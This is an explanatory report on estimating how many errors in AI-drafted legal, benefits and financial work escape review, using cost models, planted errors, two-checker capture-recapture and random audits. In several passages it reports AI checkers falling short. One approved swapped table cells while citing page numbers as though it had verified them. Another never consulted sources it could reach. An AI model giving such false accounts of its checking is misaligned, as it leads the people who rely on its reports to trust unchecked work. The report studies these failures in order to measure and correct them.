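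Much of the gap could be because the pathologists had the tissue in front of them, while the caseworkers had to rely on memory. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If the same is true of lawyers, they will defer more readily to a summary of a 60-page judgment than to a date they can look up.

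Showing reviewers where to look may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, calculated from the judgments of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The experiment tested the two aids together, so the gain could have come from either.

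### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Lijo cites a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner and get used to answering "no".

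If reviewers of AI drafts behaved the same way, cutting the drafting error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce the rate of errors that get past review from 3.5% to 0.3%. The better AI would still be much safer, but the errors that get past review would fall only about 12-fold, while errors in the drafts fell 50-fold. Reading a brief differs from searching a picture, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

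The low-prevalence effect also suggests that the experiments with doctors may overstate the catch rate in ordinary work. The advice contained an error in half of the physicians' cases and in 12 of the radiologists' last 40. A lawyer who sees one fabricated citation in a hundred briefs has less reason to stay alert. An office that measures a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors faces the same problem.

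### Lijo's model of checking

Reviewers may also stop checking because more checking does not seem worth the time. Lijo models this choice in his preprint of October 2026. He treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error that is there within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k),

where k is the average time it takes to find one. If k is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each further 5 minutes finds 63% of whatever is left, so the return on checking keeps shrinking.

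In Lijo's example, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error costs 600 minutes later on. Finding an error before release therefore saves 590 minutes. If a share r of drafts would still contain an unfound error, one more minute of checking finds an error in about r/5 of the drafts and saves 590 × r/5 minutes on average. Checking should stop when this saving falls to one minute, which happens when

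r = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%.

The drafting error rate does not appear in this calculation. A well-informed worker who starts with worse drafts checks them for longer, until the remaining risk falls to the same 0.85%.

| Drafting error rate | Checking time per draft | Catch rate | Caught per 1,000 drafts | Escaped per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 11.5 | 8.5 |
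| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 291.5 | 8.5 |

When the drafting error rate falls from 10% to 2%, reviewers spend eight minutes less checking each draft, and the same number of errors escape, 8.5 per 1,000 drafts. Caught errors fall from 91.5 to 11.5 per 1,000 drafts, so an office that judged the AI by its log of caught errors would see an eightfold improvement even though its clients received as many errors as before. Better AI reduces escaped errors only once the drafting error rate is below 0.85%, where checking is no longer worthwhile.

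Making errors easier to find would help those clients. If linking each figure to its source halved k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42%, and reviewers would let through half as many errors at each of the three higher drafting error rates.

The constant escape rate depends on strong assumptions:

- The worker knows the true drafting error rate. Someone who believes it is 1% when it is 10% checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of the drafts go out with an error.
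- The worker counts costs that fall on other people. If an escaped error costs a benefits claimant 600 minutes but costs the caseworker only 60, a caseworker who considers only the smaller figure will not check at all until the drafting error rate exceeds 10%.
- Every error can be found with enough time. No amount of reading will reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. If a fifth of errors are like this, the escape rate is about 2.8% when the drafting error rate is 10% and about 1.2% when it is 2%, so better drafts do reduce escaped errors.
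- The chance of finding an error follows the exponential curve. Lijo tried curves of other shapes and found that the escape rate then drifted as the drafting error rate changed.
- The worker decides how long to check and keeps going for that long. If the worker stops at the first error, the escape rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong and 0.60% when 30% are, so better AI lets slightly more errors through.
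- Each draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs introduce no new errors, and reviewers never mistake correct work for an error.

The model's most useful prediction is that workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy will check less and let more errors through. This prediction does not depend on the exponential curve. In the example, believing that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves a worker about 12 minutes of checking per draft, provided the true rate is above 8.5%. But each draft takes 33.5 minutes more in total once the time lost to the extra escaped errors is included. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes.

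Lijo also cites a study that fits this prediction, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% reached the correct answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60.0% reached the correct answer. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may not have thought an experimental task worth much checking. Lijo acknowledges that the published data cannot separate these explanations.

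### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested his predictions on an AI reviewer because he could control what it believed about the drafts. Each draft was a short brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all, taken from their SEC filings. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a financial statement at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error it missed as 10 hours lost.

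In the main comparison, Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of 40 briefs (30%). The reviewer caught all 12 when he told it the true error rate. When he told it that only 3% of briefs were wrong, it made about 7 fewer lookups per brief and missed 9 of the 12, or 22.5% of all 40 briefs.

The reviewer's decision not to check every figure was reasonable given the error rate it had been told. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected it. A warning to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then looked up nothing, and 7 of the 12 wrong briefs got through.

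The experiment supports the prediction about misplaced trust but not the constant escape rate. When at least 10% of briefs were wrong and the reviewer knew it, no errors escaped, because nine lookups were enough to find every error. The reviewer also checked either nothing or everything in 96% of the reviews where it knew the true rate, whereas the theoretical model predicts a gradual change in effort. Lijo tested a single AI model that was told its costs explicitly, so the results are not direct evidence about people. But they matter to firms that use one AI to check another, because an outdated error rate in the instructions could stop most of the checking.

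### Reviewing only what software flags

Many offices cannot review everything, so they use software to flag the items most likely to be wrong. How much this helps depends on R, the share of all errors that falls within the reviewed part. In the first section's example, 5% of outputs were wrong (q), reviewers looked at 20% of all outputs (b), and R was 60%, so the formula q(1 − R)/(1 − b) gave an error rate of 2.5% among the unreviewed outputs. If reviewers had chosen the 20% at random, the reviewed part would have contained only 20% of the errors, and the rate among the unreviewed outputs would have stayed at 5%.

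An office cannot calculate R from the reviewed outputs alone. Suppose reviewers look at 2,000 of 10,000 outputs and find 300 errors. If those are 60% of all the errors, 2.5% of the unreviewed outputs are wrong. If they are only 30%, there were 1,000 errors in total and 8.75% of the unreviewed outputs are wrong. The reviewers' records would be identical in both cases, so someone also has to check a sample of the outputs that the software did not flag.

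R also depends on the flagging method and the type of work. *Auditing the Judge* compared two ways of choosing which answers to review after three small AI models solved maths problems. One used the model's own judgment of its answers, and the other used a separate program trained to detect signs of error in the model's internal activity. With 5% of answers reviewed, the trained program found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors. It was less accurate when trained on one set of problems and used on another. A flagging tool that works well on employment contracts may therefore miss many more errors in leases.

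Reviewers also miss errors in the outputs they check. If they catch only 80% of the 300 errors in the 2,000 flagged outputs, 60 remain, so 3% of the reviewed outputs are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the unreviewed ones. The outputs marked as reviewed would then be slightly less reliable than the rest, because the software flagged the ones most likely to be wrong.

False alarms use up reviewers' time and may teach them to dismiss flags. Williams describes a test of AI citation checkers on legal briefs with planted errors. The checker that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

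Flags can also narrow what a reviewer looks at. In one design simulated in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, reviewers check only the flagged item in each flagged case. They might correct a mistyped wage and approve the case without noticing a wrong rent figure that the software missed. The narrow check may still be the best use of limited staff. Under the study's main assumptions, reviewing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. But those assumptions include how often the AI and the reviewers succeed, which nobody has yet measured in a real office.

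### The Louisiana brief

A Louisiana lawyer used Claude to write a motion to keep evidence out of a personal injury case. A law clerk checked the first draft and found fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it, The Straits Times reports. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

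The clerk caught some of the false quotations by looking them up, and told the lawyer. The news report does not make clear where the other seven came from. The clerk may have missed them in the first draft, or Claude may have introduced them while making the corrections. A more careful clerk could have caught them if they were in the first draft, but if Claude added them later, only a check of the corrected draft would have helped.

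The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer more suspicious of the rest of the brief, because several false quotations in one draft are evidence that the AI was doing badly on that task. Instead, he treated the draft as sound once Claude had corrected it, which is how Lijo's model treats any repaired draft. He told the court that he had believed the AI's output was accurate. In an order of 18 May 2026, the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but granted part of his motion.

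## Measuring the catch rate with planted errors and independent checkers

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, an office needs errors it already knows about. It can plant them, or it can have two people check the same drafts separately and test each person on the errors the other found.

### Planting errors

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace the planting method to Mills, who in 1972 had one member of a software team insert errors in a program and another look for them. An office could do the same with AI drafts:

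1. Someone who will not review the drafts inserts 20 errors and records where they are.
2. The reviewers check the drafts as usual, without seeing the list.
3. They find 15 of the planted errors, so their catch rate is 15/20 = 75%.
4. They also find 30 real errors. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, those 30 are 75% of the total.
5. The drafts therefore contained about 30/0.75 = 40 real errors, and the reviewers missed 10 of them.
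6. Someone removes the 5 planted errors that the reviewers missed.

In general, if reviewers find m of M planted errors and n real ones, the drafts contained about n × M/m real errors.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Reviewers who catch 15 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 53% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts the number of real errors between 34 and 56. If they caught 150 of 200, the estimated number of real errors would narrow to between 37 and 44.

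The estimate also depends on real errors being as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch 75% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, the 30 real errors they found are half of 60, so they missed 30 rather than 10.

Calculating a separate catch rate for each type of error improves the estimate. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 fabricated citations and 10 misrepresented cases, and the reviewers caught all of the fabricated citations but only 5 of the misrepresented cases. If the 30 real errors they found were 5 fabricated citations and 25 misrepresented cases, the estimate becomes 5 + (25 × 2) = 55 instead of 40. Litvak proposes the same correction for errors in scientific papers, so that each error found of a type with a 10% catch rate would count as ten. He points out that the correction fails for any type that nobody catches, because multiplying a count of zero still gives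 zero.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Mistakes that people make without noticing are hard to imitate on purpose. People who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define, and they may not think of some kinds at all. Aurigemma and Panko report that in software, planting has given good estimates of how many easy-to-find errors remain, but not of how many hard-to-find ones remain.

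They tested the assumption on accounting spreadsheets in which business students had made their own mistakes while building a two-year projected income statement. Other students then looked for these natural errors and caught about the same share as people had in studies with planted errors. But two error-checking programs were "almost useless" on the 97 natural errors in 44 of the spreadsheets. In an earlier test by Nixon and O'Hara with 17 planted errors, two other programs had scored 80% and 84%. The programs were different, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that tests with planted errors can overstate the catch rate of software much more than that of people.

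This may be partly because the earlier tests contained few planning errors, such as leaving out a required calculation. These errors leave less trace in a spreadsheet than a mistyped formula does.

An office could reuse errors its AI has really made instead of inventing them, but it knows only about the ones somebody caught, which are probably easier to find than the rest. *To Err Is Human* planted 90 invented errors in copies of five papers that members of its team had helped to write, so that it could include errors only a specialist would recognise. Its AI checker caught 60.0% of the planted errors, and people confirmed 83.2% of its flags in other papers, so its raw counts need correcting for both misses and false alarms.

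### Tests of human reviewers

No published study appears to have planted errors in AI-drafted court filings and counted how many the lawyers caught. Williams notes that researchers have measured such catch rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. In benefits work, Gosciak and colleagues ran a similar experiment with deliberately wrong chatbot suggestions. But it tested answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas a caseworker reviewing a finished decision has to notice the problem without being asked about it.

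There is more evidence on spreadsheets, which matter in financial work. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2004 study in which Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience, to find them. Anderson also ran 11 checking programs on the same spreadsheet.

| Planted error | Caught by people | Caught by software |
|---|---|---|
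| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula adds values it should not | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

The catch rate would have been 58% if Anderson had planted only formulas with a missing variable, and 2% if he had planted only date problems. An overall rate therefore means little unless the mix of planted errors resembles the mix in real work.

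*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reviews experiments in which people checked spreadsheets cell by cell. Working alone, even experienced developers caught only about half of the errors. Teams of programmers who inspected computer code line by line found around 80%. These people were looking for errors and had time, so someone skimming an AI-drafted spreadsheet before a meeting would probably catch fewer.

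### Tests of AI reviewers

Researchers have tested AI reviewers much more often, because they can run the same document through many systems cheaply. For example, Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors.

Litvak planted 10 errors in each of 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that some measures might be unreported.

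These catch rates depend heavily on which errors Litvak chose to plant. The models caught his first set too easily, so he replaced it with subtler errors, made partly by deleting text. GPT-5.5 would have scored higher on the first set, but neither score measures its catch rate for real errors, because nobody knows what mix of errors real psychology papers contain.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 planted errors but made 704 comments in total. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, and some may have been wrong. An AI model also matched comments to planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its results.

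In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewers on them. They also gave each reviewer a clean copy of every paper to measure false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly false. Giving GPT-5.5 a short list of error types to look for raised its catch rate on the astrophysics papers from 60.5% to 68.9%, but also raised the share of false flags from 8.7% to 17.1%, which a test that counted only catches would have missed.

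The hardest errors to catch in the astrophysics papers were false statements about what a cited paper had found. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which opens the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these errors. No other reviewer caught more than 26.7%. The AI agent Claude Code, another of the reviewers, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, so giving a checker access to sources does not ensure that it will consult them.

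A checker can also claim to have consulted a source without doing so properly. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers swapped two columns and some of the rows in a table of information taken from 10 documents, then asked an AI to check the table. The AI approved all 40 cells affected by the swaps and gave page numbers for the information in them. An office could easily take those page numbers as proof of a careful check, but a few planted errors would show that they aren't.

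### Keeping the test close to ordinary work

People may check more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested. AI reviewers also catch more errors when told to look for them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and gave the papers to two AI models. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check figures and claims. Suppose an office's ordinary reviews found 30 real errors. If the office had measured a catch rate of 22.2% in a test, it would estimate a total of 135 errors, whereas the ordinary rate of 12.1% would give 248.

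An office should therefore test an AI checker with the exact instructions it uses every day, without revealing how many errors were planted. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), researchers told models how many errors to expect in a text. GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right *number* of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on both. The scorer should match each flag to a planted error, as Alharbi did by requiring a review to identify both the location and the nature of the mistake.

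With human reviewers, an office could plant errors continually instead of running a one-off test. Staff would know that any draft might contain a planted error, so they would probably check more carefully. The measured catch rate would still be valid, but only while the planting continued, because staff would take the same extra care with ordinary work.

Planted errors also have to be rare, because of the low-prevalence effect. If an office plants one error per 100 drafts, it needs 2,000 drafts to plant 20. Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors in each altered copy to save money. They found no sign that a glaring error distracted reviewers from a subtle one in the same copy, but they could not tell whether several errors in one copy made reviewers more alert.

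Someone must then remove every planted error that the reviewers missed. A planted case left in a filing is a fabricated citation, and the court is unlikely to accept a test as an excuse. The person with the list can block release until all 20 errors are gone, but restoring the original text may undo a reviewer's other corrections to the same paragraph. In accounts, a planted entry in the live ledger would be a false record, so the office would have to use a copy. But the bookkeeper may recognise the copy as a test if that month's accounts are already closed.

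### Two independent checkers

Two checkers can provide an estimate without any planted errors. In 1975 the mathematician George Pólya considered two proofreaders who read the same text separately. Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out his argument. If the text contains e errors and the proofreaders catch shares p and q of them, they find about

a = pe and b = qe

errors. If they work independently, one of them also catches a share p of the errors that the other finds, so the number they have in common is about c = pqe. Then

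ab/c = (pe × qe)/(pqe) = e.

The unknown catch rates cancel, leaving the total number of errors. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing some, then checking how many fish in a later catch are marked.

Suppose Maya finds 30 errors in a set of AI drafts, Tom finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. Tom's list can serve as a test of Maya. She found 18 of his 24, or 75%. If she catches 75% of all errors, the drafts contain 40, which is also what the formula gives (30 × 24/18).

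| | Tom found it | Tom missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya found it | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Maya missed it | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 (estimated) |
| Total | 24 | 16 (estimated) | 40 (estimated) |

Together they found 36 different errors, so about 4 remain unseen.

Klazar proved that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, provided that the readers are independent and each reader's chance of catching an error is the same for every error. His guarantee is very cautious. For Maya's and Tom's catch rates, it requires about 53,000 errors in the text for the estimate to be within 10% of the truth in 95% of cases. The usual approximation for sampling error suggests that about 85 are enough.

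With few errors, the formula is unstable and tends to overestimate. If Maya finds 5 errors and Tom finds 4, with 1 in common, it gives 20. One more in common would halve the estimate to 10, and with none in common the formula would divide by zero. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

(a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1.

This gives 14 when Maya and Tom have one error in common, 9 when they have two and 29 when they have none. For the larger example it gives 39.8, almost the same as before.

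Someone also has to confirm that each finding is a real error before applying either formula. If Maya and Tom had each raised 6 false alarms about different passages, their totals would be 36 and 30, and Pólya's formula would give 60 errors instead of 40. The estimate would also be too high if the office failed to notice that two differently worded comments described the same error.

### Shared blind spots

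Capture-recapture can fail badly even when the checkers never speak to each other. Suppose a set of drafts contains 40 easy errors and 60 hard ones, and each checker has a 90% chance of catching each easy error and a 10% chance of catching each hard one.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by each checker | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.6 | 33 |
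| Found by at least one | 39.6 | 11.4 | 51 |
| Estimate from ab/c | 40 | 60 | 53 |

For all errors together, the formula gives 42 × 42/33, or about 53. The office would conclude that two or three errors remain when there are 49. The checkers' findings mostly overlap because both find the easy errors, and under the formula this overlap implies that each finds nearly everything.

Differences this large are plausible. Panko reports that people catch nearly 90% of spelling mistakes that do not form a real word, about 70% of those that do form one, and about half of logical errors in mathematics. They catch a far smaller share of omissions.

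Applying the formula separately to easy and hard errors gives the right total in the table, but the office would have to know which errors were hard. It would also need far more hard errors. With 60, the checkers would both find only 0.6 of the same errors on average, and more than half the time they would have none in common.

Litvak's results show that checkers catch fewer errors as a group when they share blind spots. The 11 systems in his main results together missed 7 errors in 100. If they had worked independently and every error had been equally easy for a given system to find, they would together have missed about one in 6,500.

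Zubeldia and colleagues knew how many errors they had planted, so their data can be used to test capture-recapture directly. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 125 of 177 errors and Claude Code, with the same instructions, caught 108. The published correlation between their catches (0.27) implies that they both caught about 87 of the same errors. Pólya's formula then gives a total of about 155 errors. The two systems had found about 146 between them, so the formula would put the number remaining at about 9, when it was actually about 31.

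The formula is much more accurate when applied separately to numerical errors and citation errors, two of the four types. For each of these, the two systems' catches were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04). The formula gives estimates of about 45 numerical errors and 42 citation errors, and the researchers had planted 45 of each. The systems may have missed different errors because Skepthical opened the cited papers and Claude Code wrote its own programs to check the numbers.

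Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, but checkers with different specialities can make it too high. Suppose a brief contains 50 citation errors and 50 factual errors. A librarian catches 80% of the citation errors and 20% of the factual ones, and a caseworker does the reverse. Each finds 50 errors, they have only 16 in common, and the formula gives a total of 156 errors instead of 100. An office therefore can't treat the estimate as a minimum.

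A third checker can reveal some of the dependence. Suppose another checker with the same habits as the two in the table also finds 42 errors. On average, each of the other two finds 33 of these, and both find 29. From those figures, the formula estimates that the third checker's list contains fewer than 38 errors. Since it actually contains 42, the office would know that the checkers find too many of the same errors. It would still learn nothing about errors that all three always miss.

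### Why AI checkers may miss the same errors

Two AI checkers may miss the same error because they were trained on similar text containing the same falsehood, or because both lack a document that would expose it, such as a payslip. A second run of the same model is even less independent. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeats found no additional errors.

Several studies have found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. Using two more accurate models as checkers may therefore make their errors less independent.

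*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The average was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers some of the models may have seen in training. But a surprising event can make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so the figure may overstate how often models would share a mistake about a document.

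The overlap varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, as a share of the cases where at least one was wrong. Among four pairs used as examples, the share ranged from 2% to 47%. Some of this agreement comes from wrong options that almost anyone would find plausible.

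These three studies tested models that were answering questions, not checking someone else's work. Zubeldia and colleagues measured the overlap between AI reviewers directly and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54. If two checkers each catch half of 100 errors and their catches have a correlation of r, Pólya's formula estimates the total number of errors as 100/(1 + r). The estimate is 83 when r is 0.2 and 65 when r is 0.54, so even a moderate correlation can leave out a large share of the errors.

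A person and the AI that drafted the text may also miss the same errors, as with the tenant who gave the AI a wrong deadline. Automation bias adds to the problem if the reviewer reads the draft before the evidence. In benefits work, a better second checker would work out the decision from the claimant's file before seeing the draft.

Panko describes an older method in which two people independently enter the same data and a computer highlights the differences. It catches typing errors well because two people rarely make the same one. It would not catch the error if two bookkeepers both recorded a repair as equipment because they misunderstood the same accounting rule.

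### Choosing between the methods

Planting errors is a form of capture-recapture in which the planted errors are the marked ones. In the first example, the planter added 20 errors, and the reviewers found 45 errors, including 15 of the planted ones. Pólya's formula gives 20 × 45/15 = 60 errors in all. Subtracting the 20 planted errors leaves 40 real ones, as before.

Both methods assume that reviewers catch marked and unmarked errors equally often. The two-checker method marks real errors, but only those that a checker was able to find. Someone planting errors can make them as hard to find as necessary, though the errors are still artificial.

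Planting errors is the better choice when an office worries about errors that every checker might miss. The office could, for example, delete a known fact from a benefits decision and see whether anyone asks for it. Planting also needs only one reviewer. Two independent checkers are better when the AI tool is new and nobody knows its typical errors, or when a planted error could do serious harm if it got through, as in a live payment system. They require a second full check of the same work, but that check also finds real errors that the office can correct.

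An office with the resources for both methods could plant 40 errors and have two checkers search the same drafts. If Pólya's formula then puts the number of planted errors at only 25, the checkers tend to miss the same errors, and the formula's estimate for the real errors is probably too low as well.

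## Random audits of finished work

In a random audit, the office fully re-checks a random sample of released work. The share that is wrong is an estimate of the escape rate, which is the share of all released work with errors that people missed. Planted errors and independent checkers instead measure how well people check.

Errors that draw complaints or suspicion are more likely to be found than others. A random audit is as likely to pick a wrong refusal that nobody challenged as one that went to appeal. Error counts from random audits can differ greatly from counts based on complaints, as the inspector general's random sample of Medicare Advantage refusals showed.

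### What a valid audit needs

An audit can cover only the work on its list. If staff don't record their use of a chatbot, the documents it drafted will be missing from a list of AI-assisted work, and these may be the ones that nobody checked carefully. An office with unreliable records of AI use could instead draw its sample from all its work, then ask how staff produced each item in the sample.

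The list from which auditors draw cases also has to include decisions that lead to no payment, such as refusals. SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, runs a large system of random audits. Its rules, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, require each state to document how it compiles its list and to draw two samples. One covers households receiving benefits, and the other covers "negative" cases, in which the state refused, suspended or ended benefits.

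A computer should choose the files, because a manager asked to pick typical ones may pick tidy ones. The auditors must then account for every file drawn, including those that are hard to check. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025), states completed about 84% of the reviews they should have done that year, and Hawaii completed only 55%. Suppose auditors draw 1,000 files, complete 840 and find errors in 84. The error rate is 10% among the completed files, but it could be anywhere from 8.4% to 24.4% for the whole sample, depending on how many of the other 160 files contain errors.

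Each re-check has to go back to the original payslips, invoices or court decisions. An auditor who only rereads the finished document will probably miss the same errors as the first reviewer.

The auditor should not know the first reviewer's verdict either. Everything the office released has passed review, so an auditor who sees only released work can infer the verdict. The office can hide it by mixing in some drafts that reviewers rejected, which it then leaves out of the calculation.

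Audits of SNAP, the US food aid programme, show how treating cases differently depending on the result of a first review can bias the error count. *SNAP QC Update*, a memo on the programme's quality control, lists extra scrutiny of cases with errors among the biased practices. Rechecking only those cases can lower the count but never raise it, because errors that the first review missed are not rechecked. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that states were sending such cases to committees to mitigate the errors.

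After several reviews of the states' methods, USDA decided not to publish national error rates for 2015 and 2016. The official rate was 3.66% in 2014 and 6.30% in 2017. Some of that rise probably came from states measuring errors more honestly rather than making worse decisions, but the published rates don't show how much.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose 5% of an office's letters are wrong. A letter chosen at random then has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that 59 such letters are all right is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 letters can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. After n items with no errors, the upper bound u on the error rate is the solution of (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

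u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a check of 300 items finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is just below 1%. Lijo applies the same formula to an example in which checking drafts stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% are wrong. Showing that an AI tool has reached that level requires checking 352 drafts and finding no errors.

Small trials show very little by this standard. Williams describes how a lawyer might try a tool on a handful of documents, find the results acceptable and rely on it from then on. Finding no errors in ten documents is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

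If the audit does find errors, the office needs a range around the observed share. One that works well for small shares is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. If p is the share of the sample that is wrong, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 12 errors in 300 letters, p is 4% and the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%.

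| Letters audited | Upper bound if none are wrong | 95% interval if 4% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.4% to 4.8% |

Halving the width of the interval takes a sample about four times as large. The total number of letters hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. These figures also assume that the auditor notices every error in the sample and never marks correct work as wrong.

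An audit like this can be used to estimate how many errors reviewers miss, which can't be worked out from the number they catch. The first section described an organisation whose reviewers found 40 errors in 10,000 documents, which was compatible with 10 escaped errors or with 1,960. Suppose it now audits 300 of the released documents and finds 12 errors. That rate implies about 400 escaped errors in the 10,000 documents, so the reviewers caught 40 of about 440, or 9%. The audit's interval is about 230 to 690 escaped errors, which gives a catch rate between about 5% and 15%. This is imprecise, but it rules out reviewers catching most of the errors.

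### Auditing risky work more heavily

Auditors can often learn more from the same effort by dividing the work into groups, called strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. Suppose an office has sent 1,000 letters about complex cases and 9,000 about routine ones. Unknown to the office, 20% of the complex letters and 1% of the routine ones are wrong, for an overall error rate of 2.9%. Auditing a complex letter takes an hour, and a routine one takes 20 minutes.

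| Plan | Complex letters | Routine letters | Margin of error (percentage points) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | about 50 | about 450 | ±1.5 | 200 |
| 300 at random | about 30 | about 270 | ±1.9 | 120 |
| 300, more from complex cases | 90 | 210 | ±1.5 | 160 |
| 300, nearly all from complex cases | 250 | 50 | ±2.5 | 267 |

Checking 90 complex and 210 routine letters gives the same precision as a simple random sample of 500, in four fifths of the time. But an office that spends nearly all its effort on the complex letters gets a less precise estimate than if it had ignored risk. The routine letters make up 90% of the total, so a small uncertainty about their error rate has a large effect on the overall estimate.

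The office has to weight the results by each group's share of all letters. If it finds 18 errors among the 90 complex letters sampled and 2 among the 210 routine ones, the overall estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.95%, or about 2.9%. Dividing 20 errors by 300 letters would give 6.7%, more than twice as much.

The office does not need to know accurately which letters are risky. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every letter has some chance of selection and the weights are right. If the office leaves routine letters out of the audit because it assumes they are fine, it learns nothing about errors in 90% of its work.

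### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers already use random samples to find out what a search has missed. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. When there are millions of files, lawyers use software to discard most of them unread. An elusion test checks a random sample of the discarded files to estimate what share of them is relevant.

In litigation over Biomet's hip implants, the company used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. According to the judge's order of April 2013, sampling indicated with 99% confidence that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the 15.6 million discarded documents were relevant, or about 86,000 to 207,000 documents.

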